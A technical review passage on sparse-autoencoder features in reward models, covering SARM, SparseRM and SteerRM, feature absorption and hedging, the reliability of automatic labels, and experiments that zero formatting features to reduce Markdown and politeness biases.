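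A comparison with ArmoRM, the older model that combines scores on named attributes, would also have been useful, because Zhang and colleagues argue that sparse features offer finer control than such models. They could have raised the weights on a safety attribute in ArmoRM and a safety feature in SARM until each edit corrected the same number of safety rankings, then counted the rankings each edit broke elsewhere. They include ArmoRM only in the benchmark comparison, using its score from the public leaderboard.

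Other researchers could run these checks on the released model, although they would have to edit the weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues' online demo takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and its instructions don't mention a way to change a feature's weight.

### What the benchmark results measure

Much of the rest of the article concerns accuracy. Forcing a reward model to work through a small number of active features might have made it worse, and the benchmark results suggest that any such cost is small. This table shows the main version of SARM, two variants, and a conventional reward model from Skywork, the source of SARM's training pairs:

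| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| Autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |

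SARM-4B has the highest overall score of the models that Zhang and colleagues list, which include GPT-4.1 at 72.3 but not every model on the leaderboard. According to the model card, *SARM* (2025), the released model scored 73.79 and ranked 18th on 11 December 2025.

Most of SARM's lead over the Skywork model comes from the ties domain, and SARM does worse on safety and factuality. Training the autoencoder on sentence endings also helps mostly with ties and focus. The version trained on all tokens did slightly better on safety, the subject of the editing test.

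The demonstration lacks a comparison with a Llama model cut off at the same layer, trained on the same pairs, and given an ordinary head with no autoencoder. Without it, one can't tell whether sparse features improved accuracy or whether half of a Llama model is enough for this benchmark. The randomly initialised encoder doesn't answer this, because a random layer of 65,536 units may be worse than no extra layer.

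These scores don't measure control, because they come from the unedited model. A model can rank answers accurately while spreading "harmfulness" over 50 features, none of which an editor could use alone. For example, when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features from 48 to 240 in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9.

Whether 48 or 240 features are active matters a lot to an editor. The 3B model's autoencoder has 49,152 features, so the average feature can be active on at most 0.1% of answers with 48 active features and 0.5% with 240. An edit would therefore affect, on average, up to five times as many answers with 240. With 48, it might be easier to find all the features for a concept, or harder if the concept is split among narrower features. The accuracy scores can't show which setting gives better control.

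The choice of layer did affect accuracy. With the autoencoder at layer 7 of the 3B model's 28 layers, the overall score was 36.2. It rose to 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14, then changed little. Early layers apparently don't contain enough information about answer quality, even after training. Zhang and colleagues chose the middle layer as a compromise between accuracy and size, but did not compare how well edits worked at different layers.

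### Features that change during training

The autoencoder learned its features from the hidden states of the original Llama model. Zhang and colleagues then trained the layers that produce those states. The encoder stayed frozen, but its input changed, so the same feature could activate on different texts than before.

Suppose a feature initially activates on sentences about privacy. If training gives it a positive weight, the model can reduce its loss by changing the lower layers so that the feature also activates on good answers about other subjects. The feature could then become partly a detector of answers that annotators would choose, and raising its weight would reward those answers as well as talk of privacy. Nothing in the training objective discourages this, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss, which had tied the features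 to recurring patterns in the original states, is not used in the second stage.

The random-encoder variant gives some reason to take this seriously. Its units had no meaning when training began, yet it scored 68.4, above ArmoRM's 66.5. The lower layers and the head must have learned to pass information about answer quality through those units. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they froze the random encoder. If they did, the lower layers had to do most of the adapting, but otherwise some of the adaptation could have happened in the encoder, and the result is weaker evidence about SARM.

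Zhang and colleagues labelled the features after training, from texts that activated them in the finished model, so drift does not make the printed labels out of date. They also used the finished model to select the feature for the editing test. However, the features may no longer be as distinct as those of an ordinary autoencoder. A label based on a few activating texts could easily miss that a feature also acts as a general detector of good answers.

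To measure drift, researchers could run the same texts through the model before and after the second stage and check whether each feature still activates on the same ones. They could also pass the trained model's states through the full autoencoder and check whether the reconstruction error has grown. The released files include the decoder, which SARM doesn't use, so the second test needs no new training. Zhang and colleagues report neither measurement in the article. Freezing the lower layers as well would prevent drift, but the model might then score answers less accurately.

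### SparseRM: a frozen model with a less editable head

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that avoids drift in this way. They wanted to build reward models with few resources, so they left the language model unchanged, used a publicly available autoencoder for one of its layers, and trained only a small head on about 1,000 preference pairs per task.

They first run the chosen and rejected answers through the model and record which features are active at the last token. For each feature, they take the share of chosen answers on which it is active and subtract the share of rejected answers on which it is active. If a feature is active on 40% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones, the difference is 30 percentage points. They keep the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the most negative differences.

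SparseRM does not use the activations of those features to compute a score. It takes their 256 decoder vectors and measures how far the original hidden state points along each:

$$p_j = h^{\top} d_j .$$

A neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns these 256 numbers into a score. It has about 130,000 parameters, while the reward models that Liu, Li and colleagues compare it with have between 39 million and 108 million trainable parameters.

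With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, SparseRM preferred the right answer in 94.4% of pairs on a safety dataset, 90.2% on a set of adversarial prompts and 93.6% on a test of truthfulness. Liu, Li and colleagues also tried other inputs to the head:

| Input to the head | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected decoder vectors (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
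| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did nearly as well as the feature activations, and better on safety. The hidden state of a 9-billion-parameter model evidently contains so much information about these preferences that a small network can recover most of it from almost any set of directions. So high accuracy is weak evidence that a reward model relies on the concepts its features are labeled with.

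Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the advantage of their directions appears on new data. They had the language model write its own answer pairs, used a reward model to discard the pairs it ranked the wrong way round, and trained the language model on the rest. Filtering with SparseRM gave 79.9% on the safety test, compared with 78.7% for the reward model that reads the whole hidden state. SparseRM also led on the other two tests, by 0.9 and 0.3 points. These gaps are small. With 1,000 test pairs, the sampling error on the safety score alone is about 1.3 points.

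In the main text of their article, Liu, Li and colleagues don't report editing a feature to see which preferences change. The effect of such an edit would be harder to predict than in SARM. The edit would affect nearly every answer, as a head-direction edit would. The head is also nonlinear, so the size of the effect would depend on the other 255 inputs.

An editor who wanted predictable effects could instead freeze the language model and feed the feature activations into a linear head. This would combine the exact weight edits of SARM with features that can't drift. It might also lower accuracy, since using activations lowered it by about two points in the second row of the table, even with a nonlinear head. That head used only 256 features, most of them inactive on any one answer, and a head that used every feature might lose less accuracy.

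## Whether a feature stands for the concept on its label

An editor who raises the weight of a feature labelled "ethical considerations" expects to reward ethical considerations. The edit can fail to do this for three reasons. The feature may activate on something other than the concept on its label. It may stay inactive on many texts that fit the label. Even if the label is accurate, the feature may have no causal effect on the preferences the editor wants to change.

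If a feature's label is wrong, researchers need to relabel it. If the feature covers only part of the concept, they need a larger group of features, and if editing it has no effect, they need a different feature. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary language models rather than reward models. Much of it concerns simple concepts, such as a word's first letter, because researchers know exactly when a feature for such a concept should activate.

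### Features with gaps

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one of them, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's activations that are on S words, with recall, the share of S words it activates on. A perfect score is 1.) But the feature was inactive on the word "short". A different feature, 1085, activated on "short", "SHORT" and other variants.

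Feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its decoder vector pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing feature 1085 weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from its decoder vector, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

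Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it happens because autoencoders are trained to use few active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so a full description would need two active features. If the decoder vector for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction, one feature can reconstruct the state just as well. The same thing can happen whenever one concept implies another. The researchers reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

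Absorption could easily affect a feature for harm. Suppose a reward model has a broad "harmful advice" feature with a weight of −0.10, which activates at 2.0 on most harmful answers but is inactive on phishing answers because a narrow "phishing emails" feature has absorbed it. Doubling the broad feature's weight would lower the scores of most harmful answers by 0.20 but leave those of phishing answers unchanged. The unedited model may still score phishing answers correctly, because training can give the narrow feature its own negative weight, so the gap would not show up in benchmark results.

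Feature ablation has the same gap, because zeroing the broad feature leaves in place the harm direction that the narrow feature supplies. A head-direction edit should avoid this gap. In the toy model, the broad feature's decoder vector remained accurate even though its encoder had learned an exception. The hidden state of a phishing answer would still have a component along that vector, and the edit acts on this component whichever feature is active.

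Benchmarks use lenient criteria for such gaps. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a feature as representing a first letter once its F1 exceeds 0.4. A feature that activated only on words starting with that letter could reach that score while missing three quarters of them. Even at an F1 of 0.81, such a feature would miss about a third. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption only if a letter's main features are essentially inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the first-letter signal, and it uses a separate, graded measure for partial absorption.

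Changing the number of active features doesn't solve the problem. In *A is for Absorption*, autoencoders with few active features tended to have precise features that missed many cases. With more active features, they caught more cases but also produced more false activations. None of the autoencoders matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the whole hidden state with labelled examples. In a reward model, editing a feature that misses cases leaves some target answers unaffected, and editing one that activates falsely affects answers outside the target.

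A concept can also split into several features. The same researchers found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They consider this less troubling than absorption because both features are easy to identify. To detect splitting, they train a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. A marked improvement when the second feature is added suggests a split, and *Tree SAE* uses a gain of 0.03 in F1 as the threshold. An editor with labelled answers could use the same procedure to find the features to change together.

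Such groups may need to be large for the qualities that reward models judge. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on sparse features to recognise sentiment in film and product reviews, the topic of news stories, and emotions. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 58% with the best single feature, 79% with 20 features and 83% with 100, while a classifier using the whole hidden state reached 86%. The single-feature accuracy is low partly because two of the four tasks have more than two possible answers, which one feature's value can't separate well. But the gain from 20 to 100 features suggests that these concepts are spread fairly widely across features.

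Those results used activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. With the final token alone, accuracy for 20 features fell from 79% to 71%. This drop could matter for SARM, which computes its score from the final token. However, training on preferences presumably causes a reward model to concentrate more of the relevant information at the end of the text.

### Features that blend two concepts

Absorption gets worse as autoencoders get wider. But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an autoencoder is so narrow that it has fewer features than there are concepts, it will mix correlated concepts into one feature.

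The simplest case in Chanin and colleagues' work has a single feature and two concepts with perpendicular directions. The second concept occurs in 20% of the texts that contain the first, and never without it. If the feature tracked only the first concept, it would reconstruct 80% of those texts perfectly and have a squared error of 1 on the rest, an average of 0.20. Tilting its direction towards the second concept makes every reconstruction slightly wrong but lowers the average error. The calculated minimum is about 0.15, where the second concept's component of the direction is 0.24 times the first's. The autoencoder they trained settled at a ratio of about a quarter.

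In a reward model, the first concept might be step-by-step instructions and the second steps set in bold type. With the tilt above, the feature activates at 0.97 on an answer with plain steps and at 1.20 on one with bold steps. Doubling a weight of 0.10 therefore raises the plain answer's reward by 0.097 and the bold answer's by 0.120. The edit mostly rewards what the editor intended, but it also adds 0.023 for bold type. This small increase exceeds the 0.01 margin in RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example.

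If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature instead acquires a negative amount of the second concept. In either case, hedging affects both the encoder and decoder vectors, so it should distort all three kinds of edit, including the head-direction edits that avoid absorption.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained autoencoders and continued training. If the old features had been carrying parts of other concepts, the new ones should come to represent some of those parts, and the old decoder vectors should shift along the new features' directions. The vectors shifted more than chance would explain. The effect fell steeply as autoencoders grew wider but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested and the size used in the 8B-based SARM.

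Correlations in the autoencoder's training text determine which concepts a feature mixes. SARM's autoencoder was trained on web pages, where bold type and instructions may appear together more or less often than in chatbot answers. Training it on chatbot answers would fit the features to the text the reward model scores, but would probably also build in the correlations between quality and style that an editor may want to remove.

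Low reconstruction error does not reliably indicate that an autoencoder is suited to editing. Delisle and Tan cite SAEBench (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues that also tests concept detection and how well features separate concepts. Autoencoders with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably score higher on those tests. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2026 study by Chanin, which found that several benchmark measures are noisy and do not track whether an autoencoder has recovered known features.

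### Features that depend on the training run

Two autoencoders can describe the same hidden states with different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting weights. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. The features of TopK autoencoders, the kind that SARM uses, depended more on the starting weights than those of autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up a model's states but not a complete list of what the model uses.

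Delisle and Tan found a larger shared portion, with 66% of features recurring in their autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, which had 16,384 features each. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with one in the other autoencoder, so two matched features could still differ noticeably.

For SARM, this means that feature 17289, "Harmful actions and advice", might have no close counterpart in a second training run. Editing that feature would still have exactly the effect the algebra predicts in the model at hand. It is harder to know whether a published result about one feature is informative about other developers' models. Delisle and Tan report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces spanned by sets of features recur much better than the individual features, so editing groups of features may help. One could test this on reward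 models by training SARM several times, editing the best safety features in each version, and counting how often the same rankings flip.

### Labels that describe something else

Automatically written labels tend to get the general area right but the details wrong. Delisle and Tan had one language model write labels and a second test them on new texts. For 100 random features of Llama-3.1-8B, the second model ranked a text that activated the feature above a randomly chosen text that did not 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 68% when they chose inactive texts that activated a similar feature. With the two models' roles swapped, the figures were 78% and 69%.

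Editors often have to choose between similar features, such as SARM's several features for harm. A label that is accurate only about the general topic may not be enough to pick the right one.

A feature can also track something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. From the answers a model produced during reinforcement learning, they selected 1,000 with high rewards as "good reasoning" and 1,000 with low rewards as "bad reasoning". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's internal states for these answers.

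Taken together, the features did not separate the two groups. Their silhouette score was 0.005, where a score near 0 means the groups overlap and a score near 1 means they are well separated. The score rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and mapped these onto a low-dimensional plot. A reader might have concluded from this increase that the selected features detect sound reasoning.

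However, the good and bad answers also differed in simpler ways. The median good answer had 1,211 words and the median bad one 453. Ninety-nine percent of the good answers put a final result in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and 17% of the bad answers never closed their reasoning section. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another, given the text of the answers but not the model's internal states, scored 0.84. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete.

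They also tried a public autoencoder trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed the same selection test, and its 50 most different features had a silhouette score of only 0.02. They therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 answers.

The evidence for completeness is weaker than the title suggests. The score of 0.70 varied by 0.20 across parts of the data and was lower than the text classifier's 0.84, a difference that subject matter or reasoning itself might explain. Nagilla and colleagues report single runs and did not test the effect of changing any feature. But they do show that the separation alone is not enough evidence to call these reasoning features.

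This matters for reward models because people who edit them select features in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues chose SARM's safety feature because it activated more on better answers than on worse ones. If the better answers in a dataset are also more complete, this method can select a feature for completeness. GPT-4o might then label that feature "problem-solving" because the texts that activate it contain many solved problems. Reading only the final token may increase the risk, since complete and cut-off answers differ most obviously at the end.

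To test whether a feature labeled "correctness" actually tracks completeness, an editor could compare its activation on complete wrong solutions and complete correct ones. The feature should activate more on the correct solutions if it tracks correctness, but not if it tracks only completeness. RM-Bench's pairs of responses in matching styles offer a similar control for formatting.

### Accurate labels with little effect

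Even if a feature detects humour perfectly, multiplying its weight has little effect when both answers in each pair activate it about equally, or when the weight is close to zero. In SARM, an editor can spot both problems from the recorded activations and margins, but this doesn't work for edits inside a network.

The best-known tests of such edits involve steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to a language model's hidden state while it generates text. AxBench (2025), by Wu and colleagues, compared steering by sparse features with prompting and with simpler ways of finding a direction. *Feature Hedging* notes that the sparse features did worse at both steering and detecting concepts. It also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that linear probes detected concepts better than sparse features, even when the probes had very few training examples.

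Arad and colleagues (2025) replied that the choice of features explained much of the steering result. Features that activate on a concept do not necessarily make a model write about it, and choosing features by their effect on the output closed much of the gap.

The poor steering results in AxBench are weak evidence against weight edits, because the two interventions work differently. Steering adds a concept to a hidden state that may not have contained it, and the model then has to process the altered state through its later layers and produce fluent text. A weight edit leaves the hidden states unchanged and rescales a contribution to the score that already exists. Poor detection is much more relevant, because a weight edit affects only the answers on which the feature is active. Arad and colleagues' advice is also easy to follow in SARM, where each feature's effect on the score is known.

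Delisle and Tan tested feature edits with a design that reward-model researchers could reuse. They used sentences in which a language model has to choose between "is" and "are". They wrote two variants of each sentence, one that switched the subject between singular and plural and a control that switched only another noun. They copied up to five feature activations from the first variant into the original sentence. An edit succeeded if it reversed the model's choice of verb and copying the same features from the control left the choice unchanged.

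They first picked the five features from the 50 whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions in general. They then repeated the test after excluding features that help to reconstruct the dominant direction in the hidden states, and finally doubled the size of the edit:

| Model | Most damaging features | Dominant-direction features excluded | Same, with the edit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
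| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 78.7% |

In the first three models, the features that looked most important were useless for this task, and doubling the edit hardly helped. Excluding a small share of features made a large difference. Gemma-2-2B has a weaker dominant direction, and its ranking already contained suitable features. These results suggest choosing features in a reward model by their effect on the preferences in question, because the overall damage from editing a feature can be misleading.

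The successful edits relied mainly on one feature. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 31.8% with one feature and 31.9% with five. Success rates also stayed within half a percentage point when Delisle and Tan replaced the chosen features with their closest matches in an autoencoder from another training run. Features with a clear function may therefore recur across training runs even when many of the autoencoder's other features do not.

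Grammatical number is an unusually simple concept, though. On a second task, where the model had to name the person receiving an object, a variant of the same method succeeded in only 1% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for GPT-2, the best result. Qualities such as honesty or helpfulness are probably at least as hard to change by editing a few features.

### Checking labels by rewriting answers

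A more direct test of a label is to change the concept in an answer and see what happens. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this test to plain-language explanations. They train a language model to read two scored answers and propose reasons why the reward model rated one higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context".

To test an explanation, another language model first checks that the higher-scoring answer shows the behaviour described and the lower-scoring one doesn't, and picks out the phrases that show it. A rewriting model then makes two small edits around those phrases, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. It leaves everything else unchanged, including mistakes. The reward model scores both new versions, and the explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score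 and removing it lowers the score.

For one reward model, FsfairX, explanations from the best version of RewardExplainer passed both halves of the test 48% of the time, compared with 36% for explanations that GPT-4o wrote without special training. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a change of any size in the right direction counts, and an irrelevant edit could move the score in that direction by chance.

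In an easier test of the same explanations, a judge who saw only the two answers and an explanation was right 92% of the time about which answer the reward model had preferred. About half the explanations failed the rewriting test, even though nearly all described a difference that pointed to the preferred answer. An accurate feature label could mislead an editor in the same way if the feature tracks a real difference between good and bad answers but that difference contributes little to the score.

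He and colleagues also used their explanations to repair reward models. They inserted suspicious behaviours, such as padding, into rejected answers, then retrained the models on this data mixed with general preference data. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of general pairs raised it to 76.2%, so knowing which behaviours to target added about 2.5 points.

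The rewriting test depends on edits that change one thing at a time. Two AI judges gave the rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10, but some of the printed examples change more than one thing. One lower-scoring answer to the question "Why can cattle fly?" muddled its explanation with a remark about cattle having wings. To make it more direct, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward model's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The added sentence also makes the answer clearer and more obviously correct, and the reward model may have responded to that.

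The method could be adapted to check a feature's label. An editor would use the label as the explanation, rewrite answers to add or remove the concept, and record the feature's activation $z_i$ as well as the score. In SARM the total change in score divides exactly among the features:

$$\Delta r = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta z_j .$$

If adding ethical considerations to a range of answers raises the score but leaves the "ethical considerations" feature at zero, other features caused the increase, and either the label is wrong or the feature detects only some cases of the concept. To tell which, the editor could remove the ethical considerations from answers on which the feature does activate. If the activation stays high, the label is probably wrong. If it drops, the label fits those answers but the feature fails to activate on others. If the activation rises when ethical considerations are added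 and falls when they are removed, but $w_i\,\Delta z_i$ remains tiny compared with the margins, the label is right but the feature has too little effect to be useful at its current weight.

He and colleagues tested explanations rather than features, so it is unclear how many of SARM's labels would pass. The editor would also need control rewrites that change length, formatting or completeness but not the concept. If a feature responds to these as strongly as to its own concept, passing the test without them would not show that it stands for that concept.

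## Experiments on existing reward models: switching features off and changing the training data

Choosing features by how they respond to a controlled change in the text avoids relying on unreliable labels. Sun and colleagues did this with SteerRM, which they posted in March 2026. They wanted to stop reward models from favouring Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, without retraining the models. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they measured the effect on rankings rather than on average scores.

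### How SteerRM picks ten features

Sun and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini write questions about code, maths, reasoning and everyday topics. The model answered each question in Markdown, then produced a copy of the answer with the same wording but no formatting marks. They started with 1,000 pairs, removed near-duplicates and pairs with faulty formatting, and kept 125 per subject. They read 50 of the pairs to check that the content matched.

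They ran both versions of each answer through the reward model and encoded its hidden states with the Llama Scope autoencoders for the base Llama-3.1-8B model. For each feature $j$ and pair $i$, they averaged the feature's activation over the ordinary tokens of each version and took the difference:

$$d_{i,j} = \bar z_j(\text{Markdown}_i) - \bar z_j(\text{plain}_i).$$

A good formatting feature should have a large average difference, which they call strength, and the difference should vary little from pair to pair, which they call stability. They rescaled the average $\mu_j$ and the variation $\sigma_j$ to run from 0 to 1 and ranked features by

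$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}.$$

If we ignore the small constant $\epsilon$, a feature with a strength of 0.5 and a variation of 0.2 scores 2.5. A stronger but more variable feature, with a strength of 0.9 and a variation of 0.6, scores only 1.5.

Sun and colleagues searched layers 0 to 9, which have 131,072 features each, and zeroed the ten highest-scoring features out of about 1.3 million. The autoencoders reconstructed the reward model's states badly in later layers, presumably because preference training had changed those layers more. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They infer that reward models encode formatting in their early layers, but their search could not have found a formatting feature beyond layer 9.

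This procedure doesn't depend on the features' automatic labels. Searching those labels for "Markdown" would have missed two features that respond to Markdown formatting. Feature 10175 in layer 3 activates on the double asterisks that mark bold type, but its label is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". A layer-1 feature that activates on headings and code blocks has a label about software installation.

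The procedure also does not use the reward score. A feature can respond reliably to bold type without affecting the reward. To find out whether it does affect the reward, the editor has to set the feature to zero and rescore some answers.

### Results on six reward models

Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM on six reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B, choosing ten features separately for each. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the edit. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, and the wrong answer does in the Hard split.

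| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
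| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Hard accuracy rose in every model, by 7.3 points on average. Easy accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points and Normal accuracy by 1.0.

Part of the drop in Easy accuracy is intended. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of whichever answer has more formatting. On content alone, it scores the wrong answer 0.2 higher in one pair and the right answer 0.2 higher in another. On Easy comparisons, the right answer gets the bonus, so its margins are +0.1 and +0.5. The model gets both pairs right, but the first only because of the formatting. On Hard comparisons, the wrong answer gets the bonus, so the right answer's margins are −0.5 and −0.1 and the model gets both pairs wrong. Without the bonus, the model gets the first pair wrong and the second right, whatever the formatting. Easy accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and Hard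 accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, while Normal accuracy stays at 50%.

An edit that removed the whole style bonus and nothing else would therefore bring Easy and Hard accuracy to about the Normal level. Easy accuracy stayed above Normal in all six models after the edit, so a smaller bonus could explain all of the Easy losses. But much of the bias remains, since the average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank by only about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5.

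Length probably accounts for some of what is left. RM-Bench's elaborate answers are longer as well as more formatted, and one of the three Hard comparisons is between a concise right answer and a detailed wrong one, both in plain text. Removing formatting features should barely affect that comparison, so if SteerRM works as intended, the gains should come from the other two. Sun and colleagues report only the average for each split, so readers can't check this.

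Normal accuracy fell in all six models, but only by 0.2 to 2.2 points, so they can fairly describe it as stable. Because the styles are matched, a formatting bonus can have little effect, so these small losses suggest that the edit slightly impairs the models' judgement of content.

### A Gemma model and a test on politeness

SteerRM needs an existing autoencoder that fits the reward model's base model. To check that it isn't limited to Llama, Sun and colleagues tried it on a reward model built from Gemma 2 2B, using the public Gemma Scope autoencoders. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal was almost unchanged at 68.1%. The Llama models showed a similar pattern.

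They also tested a bias towards politeness. They took 200 plain-text maths and code pairs from RM-Bench and had GPT-4.1 mini add small courtesies such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. The Skywork model's accuracy dropped from 65.5% to 61.0%. They then used the same procedure to find politeness features and zeroed them, and accuracy on the polite versions recovered to 66.0%.

This suggests that the method can be applied to other biases, but the numbers are small. Adding courtesies reduced the model's correct rankings by a net 9 out of 200, and the edit increased them by 10. The edit must therefore have corrected at least one ranking that the model had got wrong before the courtesies were added. Sun and colleagues don't report how the edited model did on the original pairs, which would show how many other rankings changed.

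### Features borrowed from another model

If every Llama-based reward model has the same formatting features, an editor could find them once and reuse the list. Sun and colleagues tested this by zeroing the ten features they had found in the Skywork model in each of the other five models. The table compares the resulting changes, in percentage points, with those from zeroing each model's own features.

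| Reward model | Hard: own / Skywork's | Easy: own / Skywork's | Overall: own / Skywork's |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | +7.4 / +8.6 | −6.7 / −11.9 | −0.4 / −2.2 |
| URM | +7.3 / +14.2 | −5.6 / −11.2 | +0.3 / +0.6 |
| Base-RM | +3.4 / +1.3 | −4.2 / −13.1 | −0.7 / −5.0 |
| Ins-RM | +6.3 / +8.2 | −3.6 / −14.8 | +0.7 / −2.2 |
| Tulu | +10.3 / +28.4 | −5.5 / −37.7 | +1.6 / −6.5 |

Hard accuracy rose in all five models, as Sun and colleagues emphasise, but overall accuracy fell in four of them. Tulu's results show why the Hard score is misleading by itself. Its Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, the largest gain from any SteerRM edit, but its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%. Easy accuracy is now below Hard accuracy, so the edited model does better when the right answer is the plainer one. Normal accuracy, which is measured on answers in matching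 styles, also fell, from 73.8% to 63.4%. Removing a style bonus can't explain that loss, so the edit must have made Tulu worse at judging content.

The borrowed features evidently exist in Tulu, since zeroing them has such a large effect, but they serve a different function there. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses them to assess clarity and structure. Reconstruction error is a less likely cause, because the edit with Tulu's own features also replaced hidden states with reconstructions and lowered Normal accuracy by only 0.2 points. It remains possible, though, because the two lists may contain features from different layers.

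Transfer worked best on URM, whose accuracy on the three splits ended up at 72.7%, 72.6% and 67.9%, close to the ideal of three equal scores. However, two of the five models tested were built from Skywork models. URM's developers fine-tuned it from the same Skywork model, and QRM's developers started from a later version. Overall accuracy fell by 2.2 to 6.5 points in the other three models.

Another odd result is that Skywork's features raised Hard accuracy more than the model's own features did in four of the five cases. If all these models shared one clear set of formatting features, the procedure should have picked nearly the same ten each time, with nearly the same results. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlap. Anyone who borrows a list would be wise to test it on all three splits with the new model first.

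### Whether the autoencoder is necessary

Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without an autoencoder. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain answers at each target layer, then subtracted this vector from the hidden states of every answer the model scored. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that sparse decomposition is "a prerequisite for effective debiasing", because the average difference mixes formatting with signals of quality.

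The comparison is too crude to support that conclusion. It subtracts the same vector $d$ from both answers in a pair, whether or not they contain any Markdown. If the reward were a linear function of the hidden state, this would have no effect on preferences:

$$w^{\top}(h_A - d) - w^{\top}(h_B - d) = w^{\top}(h_A - h_B).$$

Any change in the rankings must therefore come from later, nonlinear layers reacting to unusual states. Repeating the subtraction at successive layers probably makes this worse, because much of a hidden state carries over from one layer to the next. A difference subtracted at one layer is already partly missing at the next, where the method subtracts it again.

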